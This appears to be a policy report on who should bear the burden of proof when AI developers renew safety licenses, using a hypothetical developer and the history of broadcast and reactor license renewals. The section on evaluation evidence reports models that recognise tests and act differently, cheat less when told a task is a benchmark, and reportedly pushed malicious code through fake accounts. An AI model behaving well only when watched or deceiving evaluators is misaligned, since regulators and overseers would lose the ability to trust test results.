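| 10 | 20% | 8 | 72 | 9 |
| 10 | 60% | 4 | 36 | 9 |
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 60% | 2 | 38 | 19 |
| 25 | 60% | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 50 | 60% | 20 | 20 | 1 |

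Better evidence reduces mistakes under either rule but does not change which rule is better. The break-even ratio is (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the share of licensees that are unsafe. The share of settled cases cancels out, so the ratio depends only on how common unsafe licensees are. It is 99 if 1 in 100 licensees is unsafe and 1 if half are.

That result depends on the evidence settling the same share of safe and unsafe cases. If unsafe models are good at hiding their faults, the evidence might settle 80 percent of the safe cases but only 30 percent of the unsafe ones. Then 18 safe and 7 unsafe licensees remain unresolved, and the ratio of safe to unsafe falls to about 2.6. But danger may be easier to demonstrate than safety, since one dramatic failure can be enough. If the evidence settles 80 percent of the unsafe cases and 30 percent of the safe ones, 63 safe and 2 unsafe licensees remain,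 and the ratio rises to 31.5.

Changing who bears the burden of proof also doesn't help when the evidence is convincing but wrong. If 3 of the 10 unsafe licensees had passed every test and convinced everyone they were safe, they would keep their licenses no matter who had the burden.

The cost ratio is harder to estimate than it appears, because it depends on how much risk makes a developer "unsafe". If stopping a safe developer until it can reapply costs $5 billion, then in the original case an unsafe developer's expected cost would have to exceed $45 billion to justify putting the burden on licensees. A 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 billion, well above that threshold, but a 0.1 percent chance brings the expected cost down to $10 billion, well below it.

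Frontier AI also has only a handful of leading developers, so a regulator could not learn from experience what share of them are unsafe, as it might with drivers or restaurants. If researchers discovered that a widely used safety test was unreliable, every developer that relied on it could lose its proof of safety at once. If licensees bore the burden of proof, the whole industry might then have to stop, leaving customers with no other supplier.

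### Why evidence about AI is often inconclusive

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some are weakening faster than they had expected. They also note that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

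One difficulty is test awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it may be under evaluation. In 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model may consider this without acting on it, but a regulator that sees good behavior from such a model can't easily tell whether the model is safe or has recognized the test.

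Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring whether awareness of being tested affects what the model does. The company used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript. In 43 percent of transcripts, the judge linked test awareness to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

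It is not obvious whether safety tests make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), published by OpenAI, compared AI agents in safety tests with the same agents facing similar decisions in real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated produced no significant change. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, and a correct description moved them in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. A model that guesses wrong about the purpose of a test could therefore look more dangerous than it is.

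In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when peralice added one line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Still, if one line can affect successive versions so differently, a regulator can't apply a standard correction to every test score.

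Experts can also agree on test results but disagree about what caused them. Anthropic and AISI both found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. Improved training would justify some trust in the newer models, but if they behaved better because they knew they were being evaluated, the tests are much weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. If a license hearing could not resolve the question, the party with the burden of proof would lose.

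The problem extends to Chinese companies. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within months.

Bad behavior in a test is easier to use as evidence than good behavior. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), based on AISI's investigation of a July 2026 security incident, recommends that evaluators treat undesired behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model thinks the situation is simulated. This helps a regulator that has to prove danger, but not a developer that has to prove safety, since a model that behaves well in a test may only be acting carefully.

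### The case for affirmative safety

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Affirmative safety* that a company developing or deploying high-risk AI should have to make a proactive case that its activities keep certain risks below acceptable levels. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. They borrow the principle from other industries, including nuclear power, where a reactor's designer must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

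Under their proposal, the regulator would choose the risk categories and set a threshold for each, and the developer would have to show that it stayed below them. Their illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, major cyberattacks and widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for harms such as severe misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

Their argument rests on how people should treat systems they do not understand. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. NASA had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, and Feynman argued that the lack of a catastrophe on those flights did not guarantee that the next one would be safe unless engineers completely understood the damage. By the same reasoning, two years without an incident would not by themselves establish that a developer seeking license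 renewal was safe.

Wasil and colleagues describe three types of technical evidence:

- Behavioral evidence concerns what a model does. Testers try a wide range of inputs, including attempts to provoke harmful behavior, and the evidence becomes stronger as the inputs become more numerous, varied and realistic.
- Cognitive evidence concerns what happens inside the model. A developer might train some models to follow instructions sincerely and others to follow them only when someone is watching. It would then have to tell the two apart in situations where their outputs were identical.
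- Developmental evidence concerns how the developer built the model. In the most ambitious version, the design itself would come with a mathematical guarantee of certain safety properties.

A developer could add evidence about its security against theft, its safety culture and its plans for an emergency.

Cognitive evidence is particularly relevant to test awareness because it does not depend on how the model chooses to behave. But in 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no case in which the leading form of interpretability research had meaningfully strengthened a safety argument, and no method that could guarantee an accurate report of what a powerful model believed. Developers now use such tools in real assessments, as Anthropic did in its audit of Mythos 5.2. That audit could link awareness to the model's choices, but it could not establish what the model would have done without that awareness.

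A threshold of 1 in 100,000 also leaves open how sure the regulator has to be that the developer meets it. Under the ordinary American standard of proof, the developer only has to show that it more likely than not does. Suppose a regulator is 60 percent confident that a model's risk is below 1 in 100,000 and 40 percent confident that it is 1 in 100. The developer has met its burden, yet the weighted average of those two estimates is about 1 in 250, or 400 times the threshold. A legislature that wanted to prevent this would need to require a higher standard of proof or tell the regulator to apply the threshold to the average risk.

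### Proving a negative

One objection to affirmative safety is that it asks for the impossible, since no developer can show that a model will never misbehave for any user in any situation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws a related distinction between capability tests, which measure what a model can do, and alignment tests, which have to establish whether it will misbehave when it gets the opportunity. AISI calls the second task "a significantly harder scientific problem".

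Wasil and colleagues ask for proof that the risk is below a threshold, not that it is zero. But a very low threshold is nearly as hard to prove by testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 attempts, a tester needs about 300,000 attempts in a row without a failure. Those attempts must also resemble real use, and test awareness makes that doubtful. The thresholds that Wasil and colleagues suggest are even harder to prove, because they concern the chance of a worldwide disaster, which testers cannot measure through repeated trials.

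A developer can make its task easier by claiming less. It could argue that a model cannot cause a certain harm, or that its safeguards would contain the model even if the model tried. Neither argument requires the developer to establish what the model intends. The license would then cover only the uses the developer had proved safe, so a regulator might renew it for access through Ashdown's own servers but not for downloads.

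A licensee seeking renewal has an advantage over a first-time applicant because it has records of what its models did in real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release remains necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It favors staged releases, live monitoring, incident handling and "recurrent authorization". Evidence from real use is less artificial than test results, but much of it will concern older models. As Feynman's argument implies, it also can't rule out a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet.

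If no available evidence could satisfy the regulator, a duty to prove safety would amount to a ban. Supporters of affirmative safety can accept this, because they think that if nobody understands a powerful system well enough to show it is safe, that is a reason not to operate it. Opponents can reply that a legislature that wants to ban frontier AI should vote on a ban, not create a license that no applicant can get. The two sides disagree partly about how dangerous the models are, which can't be determined from the arithmetic of the hundred licensees.

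### The cost of stopping a safe developer

The other main objection concerns the 36 safe licensees in the example. Customers who had built products on their models would have to find replacements, and researchers would lose useful tools. If developers elsewhere faced no such duty, business could move to companies whose models were no safer. Large companies might also win more of the close cases simply because they could afford more lawyers and testers.

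Supporters of affirmative safety can answer that these losses are mostly temporary, while a catastrophe might be permanent. But if the risk threshold is 1 in 100,000, a $10 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of only $100 million at that threshold. Stopping nine safe developers, at $5 billion each, to catch one barely over the limit would cost $45 billion, far more than the expected savings. The case for putting the burden on licensees is much stronger if the unsafe developers are far above the threshold, or if the possible harm is too great to measure in dollars.

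A regulator can also reduce the harm from a wrongful refusal by choosing a less drastic measure than ending the license. It might let a developer keep offering its current model but not train a more capable one until the evidence improved, or renew the license for six months with closer monitoring. The burden of proof could then vary with the stakes. Ashdown might have to prove that a new and much more powerful model was safe, while the regulator would have to prove danger before withdrawing an older model that hospitals relied on.

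### Dividing the two duties

A legislature could require the developer to produce evidence while leaving the regulator to prove its case. The developer holds most of the relevant information, including its training records and internal test results, and the regulator may have no other way to get it. Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (September 2026) that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Under a license with a duty to produce evidence, a refusal like that could lead to suspension without proof that the model was dangerous.

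Suppose that such a duty raised the share of settled cases in the example of the hundred licensees from 60 to 80 percent. If the regulator still bore the burden of persuasion, the number of unsafe licensees that continued would fall from 4 to 2, and no safe licensee that produced its evidence would have to stop. If that burden also shifted to licensees, the last 2 unsafe licensees would have to stop, along with 18 safe ones.

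The improvement depends on the developer already having the missing evidence. If cases remain unresolved because the developer has withheld its results, a duty to produce them could settle many. But if the cause is that models can tell they are being tested, the developer may be as unsure as the regulator, and more documents will not help either of them.

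## What happened when American broadcasters had to renew their licenses?

American radio and television stations have held expiring licenses for almost a century. They nearly always kept them, even though every few years they had to apply again and persuade the government that they served the public. For decades a station also had to beat any rival that wanted its channel, until Congress abolished those contests in 1996 and let licenses run for eight years.

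### From one year to eight

Congress began licensing radio stations in 1912, but courts ruled that the law gave the government no power to limit a station's hours or signal strength. Stations switched frequencies as they pleased and drowned each other out. The Radio Act of 1927 created a commission to assign frequencies and issue licenses. In 1934 Congress replaced that commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which still regulates broadcasting.

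The 1927 law capped a license at three years. The House had wanted five but compromised with the Senate, according to *Selected FCC Regulatory Policies* (1979), a study by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office. Congress regarded the airwaves as public property and limited the term partly to stop stations from acquiring a right to their frequencies. The regulator could also review each station's conduct whenever its license expired.

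Until 1939 regulators issued licenses for only one year at a time so that they could weed out unfit stations. By the 1970s the FCC generally granted the three-year maximum. In 1981 Congress raised the maximum to five years for television and seven for radio, and in 1996 it raised both to eight, which is still the limit in the U.S. Code.

Broadcasters had complained for years about the three-year license term. In GAO's survey of 527 station managers, 77 percent were dissatisfied with it, but far fewer reported serious harm. About 21 percent said the term had substantially hurt their planning or development of facilities, 17 percent said the same of their ability to raise money, and 8 percent said the same of their ability to recruit and keep staff.

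Most stations probably accepted three-year licenses because they did not expect to lose them. Stations often sold for much more than their physical assets were worth, and supporters of longer terms argued that buyers paid this much because they were confident of renewal. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how an AI developer would plan a data center if it could really lose its license.

### Rivals for the same channel

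Two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, so a license for one applicant can shut out another. *The Recognition of Legitimate Renewal Expectancies in Broadcast Licensing* (Gold, 1980) traces the resulting contests to *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC*, a 1945 Supreme Court case. Two companies had applied for stations whose signals would have interfered with each other. The FCC granted one application and scheduled a hearing on the other. The Court called such a hearing an "empty thing", because the second company would have to dislodge a station that already had its license. The Court required the FCC to consider both applications together.

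The FCC and the courts allowed a newcomer to apply for an existing station's channel when its license came up for renewal. The FCC then had to hold a comparative hearing to decide which applicant would serve the public better, so a station could obey every rule and still lose to a better applicant. The first stage of a hearing could cost $3.5 million.

The FCC was reluctant to replace a working station. In its first comparative renewal, in 1951, it found that the challenger's owners would take a larger part in running the station and had fewer other media interests, both points in the challenger's favor. It still renewed the license of the incumbent, Hearst Radio, whose service it considered acceptable but not outstanding. According to Gold, the FCC decided only one more comparative renewal in the next 17 years.

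Regulators had good reason to trust a broadcaster's record over an applicant's promises. Applicants for new licenses used to compete by promising local live programs. In a sample of 35 cases from 1952 to 1965, the FCC found that the winners had promised such programs an average of 31.5 percent of their airtime but delivered 11.8 percent.

In 1965 the FCC tried to compare license applicants more objectively by concentrating on who owned a station and who would manage it. It would consider an applicant's past record only if that record was unusually good or bad. Four years later it applied this policy to WHDH, a Boston television station whose record it considered average. It voted three to one to give the channel to a challenger, Boston Broadcasters, according to the *Briefing Book on Broadcast License Renewal*.

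The decision alarmed the industry. A trade magazine ran the headline "Three Billion Dollars In Stations Down The Drain". The FCC soon explained that WHDH was not a true incumbent because it had been operating on a temporary four-month license, but other would-be owners had already seen an opportunity. Gold reports that rivals filed 11 competing applications in the seven years before the decision and 24 in the two years after it.

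### How renewal became the expected result

In April 1969 Senator John Pastore introduced a bill to protect incumbents. The FCC could have considered a rival applicant only after finding that renewing the incumbent's license was against the public interest. Citizen groups protested that the bill would entrench an industry in which black Americans owned and controlled very little.

The FCC then adopted a milder version on its own authority. Its *Policy Statement Concerning Comparative Hearings Involving Regular Renewal Applicants* (1970) said that a hearing would begin with the incumbent's record. If the station had given its community "substantial" service without serious deficiencies, the FCC would renew its license without comparing it with the challenger. If its service had been only minimal, a challenger that could do substantially better would get the license.

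The FCC was trying to preserve two conflicting incentives. The threat of a challenge gave stations a reason to serve the public well. But if a station could lose its license despite good service, its owner might spend as little as possible and take quick profits before the license ran out. To keep stations from waiting until a rival appeared to improve their service, the FCC refused to count any improvement made after the rival had filed. It also warned that good service only in the third year, which it called "a triennial flirtation with such service", would not make up for two years of poor service.

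The policy lasted about a year and a half. In *Citizens Communications Center v. FCC* (1971), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews many FCC decisions, held that the policy denied challengers the full comparison *Ashbacker* had guaranteed them. The court accepted that a superior record should count as "a plus of major significance", so a good station could expect to win the comparison, though it still had to go through one.

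A contest over a Florida television station settled how much that expectation counted. Cowles Broadcasting applied in October 1969 to renew its license for WESH-TV in Daytona Beach, and Central Florida Enterprises applied for the same channel two months later. Cowles had obvious weaknesses. It had in effect moved its main studio toward Orlando without permission, and five sister companies that sold magazine subscriptions had pleaded no contest to 50 counts of mail fraud. The challenger's owners had no other media interests and planned to take a somewhat larger part in running the station.

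The FCC renewed Cowles's license by four votes to three. The D.C. Circuit threw out the renewal in *Central Florida Enterprises, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979) because the judges could not follow the FCC's reasoning. The FCC had favored the challenger on several points, called Cowles's record "substantial", and chosen Cowles based on what it called "administrative 'feel.'"

The court also distinguished two reasons for favoring an incumbent. A good record can be evidence that the station will serve the public better than its challenger. Or the FCC can reward a good record to encourage investment, even if it expects the challenger to do better. The second reason gives the incumbent a much stronger advantage, and the judges wanted the FCC to say openly if it was using that reason.

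The FCC tried again in 1981 with a sliding scale that gave a strong preference for a superior record, a weaker one for a substantial record, and none for a minimal record. It argued that a challenger might not keep its promises, that stations would invest more if they could expect renewal, and that treating incumbents like new applicants could reshuffle the industry haphazardly. Cowles won again, and this time the D.C. Circuit accepted the result in *Central Florida Enterprises Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982), more than twelve years after the dispute over the three-year license began.

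This preference was called the renewal expectancy. Incumbents never had a legal right to renewal, and they still had to make their case. But a challenger had to outweigh an incumbent's decent record with little more than plans.

### WLBT and the burden of proof

At first, viewers had no right to take part in a license renewal if they wanted better programs rather than the channel for themselves. That changed because of WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, owned by Lamar Life Broadcasting.

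The NAACP, a civil rights organization, complained about racial bias at the station WLBT in 1955 and again in 1957, after the station refused it time to answer a program on the school desegregation crisis in Little Rock. When WLBT's license next came up, the FCC found some failures but called them isolated and renewed the license.

The station's record in the next few years was no better. According to the FCC's *In re Application of Lamar Life Broadcasting Co* (1968), no black people appeared on WLBT's programs "Teen Tempos", "Romper Room" and "Youth Speaks" between June 1961 and May 1964, and the station carried a single religious program for black viewers. At least one commentator used racial slurs on the air. For four weeks in September 1962, WLBT ran paid announcements from the segregationist Jackson Citizens Council that blamed Communists for racial unrest. It broadcast no reply, although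 the FCC's fairness doctrine then required stations to present both sides of controversial issues.

In April 1964 the United Church of Christ and two black Mississippi leaders, Robert L. T. Smith and Aaron Henry, asked the FCC not to renew the license of the television station WLBT. The FCC dismissed their petition because it thought viewers had no legal standing to intervene. But it took the charges seriously enough to renew the license for only one year, on several conditions, including that WLBT "immediately cease discriminatory programming patterns".

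The challengers appealed. In 1966 the D.C. Circuit ruled that representatives of the viewing public could take part, and ordered a full hearing. The FCC then divided the burden of proof. The challengers had to prove that WLBT had suppressed opposing views and denied local groups a reasonable chance to use the station. FCC staff had to prove any misrepresentation or bad faith. The station had to prove only the final point, that renewal would serve the public interest.

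The court had warned that it understood the first two assignments only as duties to produce evidence, but the hearing examiner treated them as duties to persuade. He dismissed the challengers' study of a full week of WLBT's broadcasts as "worthless". One witness testified that coverage of a lunch-counter sit-in had disappeared from the screen, and that a man at the station had confirmed by phone that WLBT had cut it. The examiner struck the man's answer as hearsay, then found "not one iota of evidence" for the charge.

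WLBT's lawyer also asked the woman who had prepared the study whether the station's newsreader had been reading wire-service copy. She did not know. The station could have answered from its own records, but the examiner never required it to.

In June 1968 the FCC renewed WLBT's license until June 1970, saying the challengers had failed to prove their charges, but it thanked them for a "marked improvement" in the station's local programs. Two commissioners, Kenneth Cox and Nicholas Johnson, dissented, pointing out that a station controls nearly all the evidence about its own programs, so it can simply deny everything if challengers bear the burden of proof.

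A year later the D.C. Circuit agreed with them. Warren Burger, soon to become Chief Justice of the United States, wrote the opinion (reproduced on the legal website Syfert). He held that the station should have had to prove it deserved renewal, and accused the examiner of a "curious neutrality-in-favor-of-the-licensee". By granting WLBT only one year in 1965, he reasoned, the FCC had already conceded that the station had not justified a full term, so WLBT should have started the hearing at a disadvantage. Burger also thought that credible testimony the station had failed to contradict should have settled the points it addressed.

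The judges considered the proceedings "beyond repair". They canceled the renewal and told the FCC to invite new applications for the channel, though they allowed Lamar Life to compete. A nonprofit group took over as interim operator in 1971.

WLBT's license had an expiry date, and the law placed the burden of proof on the station, but neither helped the challengers much while the officials in charge treated them as prosecutors who had to prove their case. People who challenge an AI license could face the same problem. If an outside researcher reported that one of Ashdown's models had deceived its users, Ashdown could reply that the researcher knew nothing about how the company had trained the model. That reply would be harder to defend if Ashdown had to produce its training records.

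### The present test for renewal

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended comparative hearings for broadcast renewals. The test that replaced them is in subsection (k) of the U.S. Code's *47 USC 309*, and works as follows:

1. The station applies for renewal. Viewers and others with a recognized interest can file a petition to deny, which must contain specific facts, normally sworn to by someone with personal knowledge of them.
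2. The FCC examines that station's conduct during the term that is ending. It must renew if it finds that the station served the public interest, committed no serious violations, and committed no lesser violations that together amount to a pattern of abuse.
3. If there is a substantial dispute about the facts, or the FCC cannot make those findings, it holds a hearing.
4. If the station fails the test, the FCC can still renew the license on conditions or for a shorter term. It can deny renewal only after giving the station notice and the opportunity for a hearing, and only if no mitigating factors justify a lesser penalty.
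5. The FCC can accept applications for the channel from other companies only after it has denied renewal. Until then it "shall not consider" whether somebody else would serve the public better.

The station generally bears the burden of proof at the hearing. But the FCC can decide who bears it on any issue that a petition to deny has raised, and it misused that power in the WLBT case.

Renewing a license for a shorter term gives the FCC an option between forgiving a station and closing it. A regulator that can only approve or refuse may approve nearly everyone, because refusal is so drastic. A one-year renewal also lets the FCC review a doubtful licensee again soon. WLBT's probationary year shows the risk that the FCC will impose a short term to avoid a hard decision and later forget why it did so.

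Subsection (k) would be a poor model for AI without changes, because it judges licensees on their past conduct. Suppose Ashdown reported the deception of May 2028 on time and broke no rule. It would easily pass the two tests that concern violations, even if it was about to release a model with the same fault. Only the vague public-interest test might let a regulator ask about the new model. A test that broad also invites abuse, and the FCC's review of ABC's licenses revived that worry in 2026.

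The FCC can also revoke a license before it expires, under section 312 of the Communications Act. The grounds include false statements to the FCC and willful or repeated violations of its rules. The FCC must first order the station to show why it should keep its license. If there is a hearing, the FCC has both the duty to produce evidence and the burden of proof, whereas at renewal the station usually has both.

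In 1979, GAO recommended licenses with no end date, random audits of stations, and a right for members of the public to seek revocation at any time. The station would normally have had the burden of proof in a revocation case, which is a less familiar arrangement for an open-ended license. Congress instead lengthened the license term and left the burden of proof in revocation cases with the FCC.

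### How often stations lost

Several of the available figures come from the D.C. Circuit, which asked the FCC in the Central Florida litigation how secure incumbents were. Another comes from an essay by the broadcasting scholar Lawrence Lichty in *Issues in Regulation*, a Broadcast Education Association collection. Lichty called the renewal process a set of myths and noted that the FCC almost never compared a station's performance with its promises.

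| Period | What the figure covers | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1973 | Stations that broke their programming promises | None lost a license for that reason alone | BEA |
| 1961–1978 | 17 comparative television renewals | 2 incumbents lost, neither on the comparison; 7 cases were still pending | D.C. Circuit |
| 1961–1978 | Comparative radio renewals | No incumbent lost on the comparison | D.C. Circuit |
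| Late 1970s | All broadcast renewals | FCC reviewed about 3,000 applications a year | GAO |
| January 1980 | Three television stations owned by General Tire & Rubber | FCC denied all three renewals, at a possible cost of $300 million | Gold |
| June 1982 | One radio renewal | FCC preferred the challenger on the comparison, for the first time since at least 1961 | D.C. Circuit |
| Up to July 1982 | Comparative television renewals | No incumbent had ever lost on the comparison | D.C. Circuit |

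By the court's count, two television incumbents lost their bids for renewal between 1961 and 1978. One had committed fraud, and the other had stopped pursuing its application. The count excludes WHDH, which the FCC and the judges had decided was not an ordinary incumbent.

Few stations faced a comparison. There were 728 commercial television stations in early 1979, so about 240 renewals fell due each year. From 1961 to 1978, the FCC averaged about one comparative television proceeding a year. For most stations, renewal meant filling in a form and waiting for the FCC's staff to approve it.

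These figures leave out stations that lost their licenses without facing a rival, so they do not give an overall denial rate. They also leave out short or conditional renewals such as WLBT's. The General Tire denials show that the FCC could take away very valuable licenses. But no television incumbent had lost a comparison with a rival by 1982, so those denials must have had other grounds.

### Did the prospect of review discipline stations?

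The low number of denials could mean that renewal was a formality and poor stations survived because the FCC would not remove them. It could also mean that the threat of losing their licenses made stations behave well enough that few deserved to lose them.

The comparative cases favor the first explanation. Rivals had good reason to challenge weak stations, and the FCC's lawyer conceded to the D.C. Circuit that rivals would not challenge a station they thought exceptional. If good behavior explained the lack of denials, some of these weaker stations should have lost. The judges said viewers would be "a trifle baffled" to learn that even the worst stations never needed replacing.

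The FCC also seems to have made little use of the evidence it had. According to a 1969 renewal study published by the FCC, officials kept viewers' complaints on file, supposedly for use at renewal, but as far as the writers knew, the letters had seldom played any part. More recently, REC Networks wrote in a practitioner's guide that the FCC promptly denies objections to a renewal based on a station's programs or hiring, and renews the license.

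How stations behaved under pressure is better evidence of discipline. After the church filed its petition in 1964, WLBT added two religious programs for black viewers, included black ministers in its rotation of services, and put black teenagers on "Teen Tempos". The dissenting commissioners wrote that the petition had "put the fear of God into" the station's management. A lawyer for the FCC's Broadcast Bureau told the commissioners that every licensee improves when it knows it is under investigation.

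Denial figures also leave out problems that stations fixed quietly. An FCC official quoted in the BEA collection said that staff approvals were not routine and that his office sometimes resolved very difficult problems with a station before granting the renewal. His claim is plausible, but he was defending his own office, and an approved application does not show how much the station had to change.

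WLBT's history suggests that an approaching expiry date was not enough to make the station improve. Its license came up for renewal repeatedly in the 1950s while the NAACP was complaining, and the station changed little. It improved when a determined opponent turned up with recordings, lawyers and a plausible chance of stopping the renewal. The expiry date mattered because it gave that opponent an occasion to act, but most of the pressure came from the opponent.

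Stations could also improve temporarily to keep their licenses. The FCC had refused to consider late improvements in several cases in the early 1960s, but it counted WLBT's when it renewed the station's license in 1968. The dissenters objected that a station could then neglect its duties for years, reform once somebody challenged it, and lose nothing. This problem would be harder for an AI regulator, which would want Ashdown to fix a dangerous model immediately and should count the repair as evidence about safety. But the regulator could still hold the delay against Ashdown when deciding how much to trust the company's next promise.

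These cases cannot prove either explanation. A proper test would compare stations that had to renew with similar stations that did not, but every American broadcaster had to renew. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that a review changed a station's behavior when somebody was prepared to contest the renewal. There is little sign that it did so otherwise.

### Scarce channels

Only a limited number of stations can broadcast without interfering with each other, so whoever holds a channel keeps somebody else off it. The contests between rivals depended on this physical limit, and in a 2026 document the FCC still used it to explain why broadcasters need a federal license when newspapers and streaming services do not.

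AI has no direct counterpart to the scarcity of broadcast frequencies. Two developers can sell models to the same customers without interfering with each other's service. Advanced chips and electricity are scarce, but companies buy them, and a safety license would not allocate them. A regulator would not need to take away Ashdown's license to make room for a better company. Comparative hearings would make sense only if a law capped the number of frontier developers.

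Much of the case for a renewal expectancy also disappears when there are no rival applicants. The regulator does not have to worry that a newcomer will break its promises or that a series of contests will reshuffle the industry. The argument about investment still applies, but a clear standard for renewal could reassure developers without giving them extra credit for past service.

The loss of rivals also has a drawback, because a company that wanted a station's channel had the money and the motive to search for all the station's faults. Since 1996 that work has fallen to viewers and advocacy groups, who can petition against a renewal but don't get the channel if they win. An AI law could give outside researchers a similar right to petition. They would need access to the developer's records, and probably some help with their costs, to investigate as thoroughly as a rival broadcaster once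 did.

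## What does a reactor license renewal re-examine?

American nuclear reactor licenses expire, as broadcast licenses do. At renewal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mainly asks whether the plant's steel, concrete and cables can safely last another 20 years. It leaves out most other safety questions because it considers them part of its everyday supervision. It also does not ask whether the owner has served the public well, and no rival can apply for the same license.

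### Why the licenses last 40 years

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 limits most power reactor licenses to 40 years but allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to renew them. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal* (1991), the notice that accompanied the first renewal rule, traces the 40-year limit to a compromise in Congress that had nothing to do with safety. The Justice Department and electric cooperatives wanted a 20-year limit because of antitrust concerns, while utilities wanted enough time to pay off a plant.

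Congress set no limit on the length of licenses for research and development reactors, a category that covered nuclear power plants until 1970. The regulator licensed those plants for 40 years anyway. The NRC takes the lack of a limit as a sign that Congress saw no special safety purpose in renewal.

The license term still came to matter for safety. NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Renewal* says engineers may have designed some parts to last 40 years because that was the length of the license. Anyone who wants to run the plant longer has to check those parts again.

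Each renewal can currently add at most 20 years. The NRC chose that limit in 1991 because it thought engineers understood how reactors age well enough to plan that far ahead, and it wanted to reassess that understanding before going further. An owner can apply as early as 20 years before the license expires, and the renewed license replaces the old one immediately. An owner that renews with 15 years left can therefore get a new license for up to 35 years.

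Some critics thought 20 years of operation was too little to show how a plant would age. The NRC replied that owners could also learn from other plants, and that utilities needed to know early whether a license would be renewed because a replacement power plant could take 10 to 14 years to build.

### The two principles of the 1991 rule

Before it wrote the renewal rule, the NRC considered three standards for an old plant: its existing requirements, those requirements plus extra reviews in areas important to safety, or the standards for a new plant. The NRC chose the existing requirements and added a review of aging.

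The rule, known as 10 CFR Part 54, rests on two principles:

- The NRC's ordinary regulation already keeps every operating plant acceptably safe, except for the effects of aging and possibly a few other problems that matter only in the added years.
- Each plant must continue to meet its current licensing basis throughout the renewal term.

The current licensing basis is the full set of requirements and commitments that a particular plant must already meet. It includes NRC regulations and orders, license conditions, any exemptions, the plant's design basis, and the owner's written commitments to the NRC, such as those made after a violation. It differs from plant to plant and changes over the license term, since the NRC can add requirements and the owner can make new commitments.

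The NRC's main argument for these principles is that an owner should fix a problem that makes a plant unsafe now, without waiting for the renewal review. Otherwise, the repair would depend on whether and when the owner applied for renewal. Only a problem that will first appear in the added years can reasonably wait, and the NRC concluded that aging was probably the only such problem common to all plants.

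The NRC conceded in 1991 that its regulation of operating reactors was not perfect, but it concluded that a full review against current safety standards "would not add significantly to safety". The NRC can renew a license without finding that the plant complies with its current licensing basis, because inspectors check compliance throughout the term by sampling the owner's work.

At renewal, a reactor owner has to persuade the NRC that it can manage the reactor's aging, but it doesn't have to prove anything on most other safety questions. The scope of a renewal review is therefore a separate choice from the license's length and the burden of proof.

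### Following a part through the review

The NRC tried the 1991 rule on several pilot plants and found that it gave owners too little credit for maintenance they were already doing. In 1995 it amended the rule to concentrate on managing the harmful effects of aging. The safety review now works as follows:

1. The owner identifies the systems, structures and components whose failure could affect safety. These include equipment that the plant would need in a fire or a total loss of AC power.
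2. From that list, the owner picks out the parts that are passive and long-lived. A passive part does its job without moving or changing its configuration or properties, and a long-lived part is one that the owner does not replace on a fixed schedule. The reactor vessel, the concrete containment, pipes and cables all qualify. The moving parts of a pump do not, because ordinary tests are more likely to reveal their decline.
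3. The owner works out how each part could deteriorate, given its material and surroundings. Years of neutron radiation make the steel of a reactor vessel more brittle, for example, so a sudden drop in temperature is more likely to crack it.
4. The owner describes how it will manage the deterioration. Operators keep small samples of steel inside the vessel and test them to track how brittle it has become. If an existing program is enough, the owner can rely on it. Otherwise it can add monitoring or inspect the part more often.
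5. The owner finds the design calculations that assumed a certain number of years of operation. It has to show that each one still holds for the longer period or put the affected part into an aging management program.
6. NRC staff check the application and inspect the plant. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel, also reviews the application. After renewal, usually before the added years begin, inspectors return to check that the owner has put its promised programs in place.

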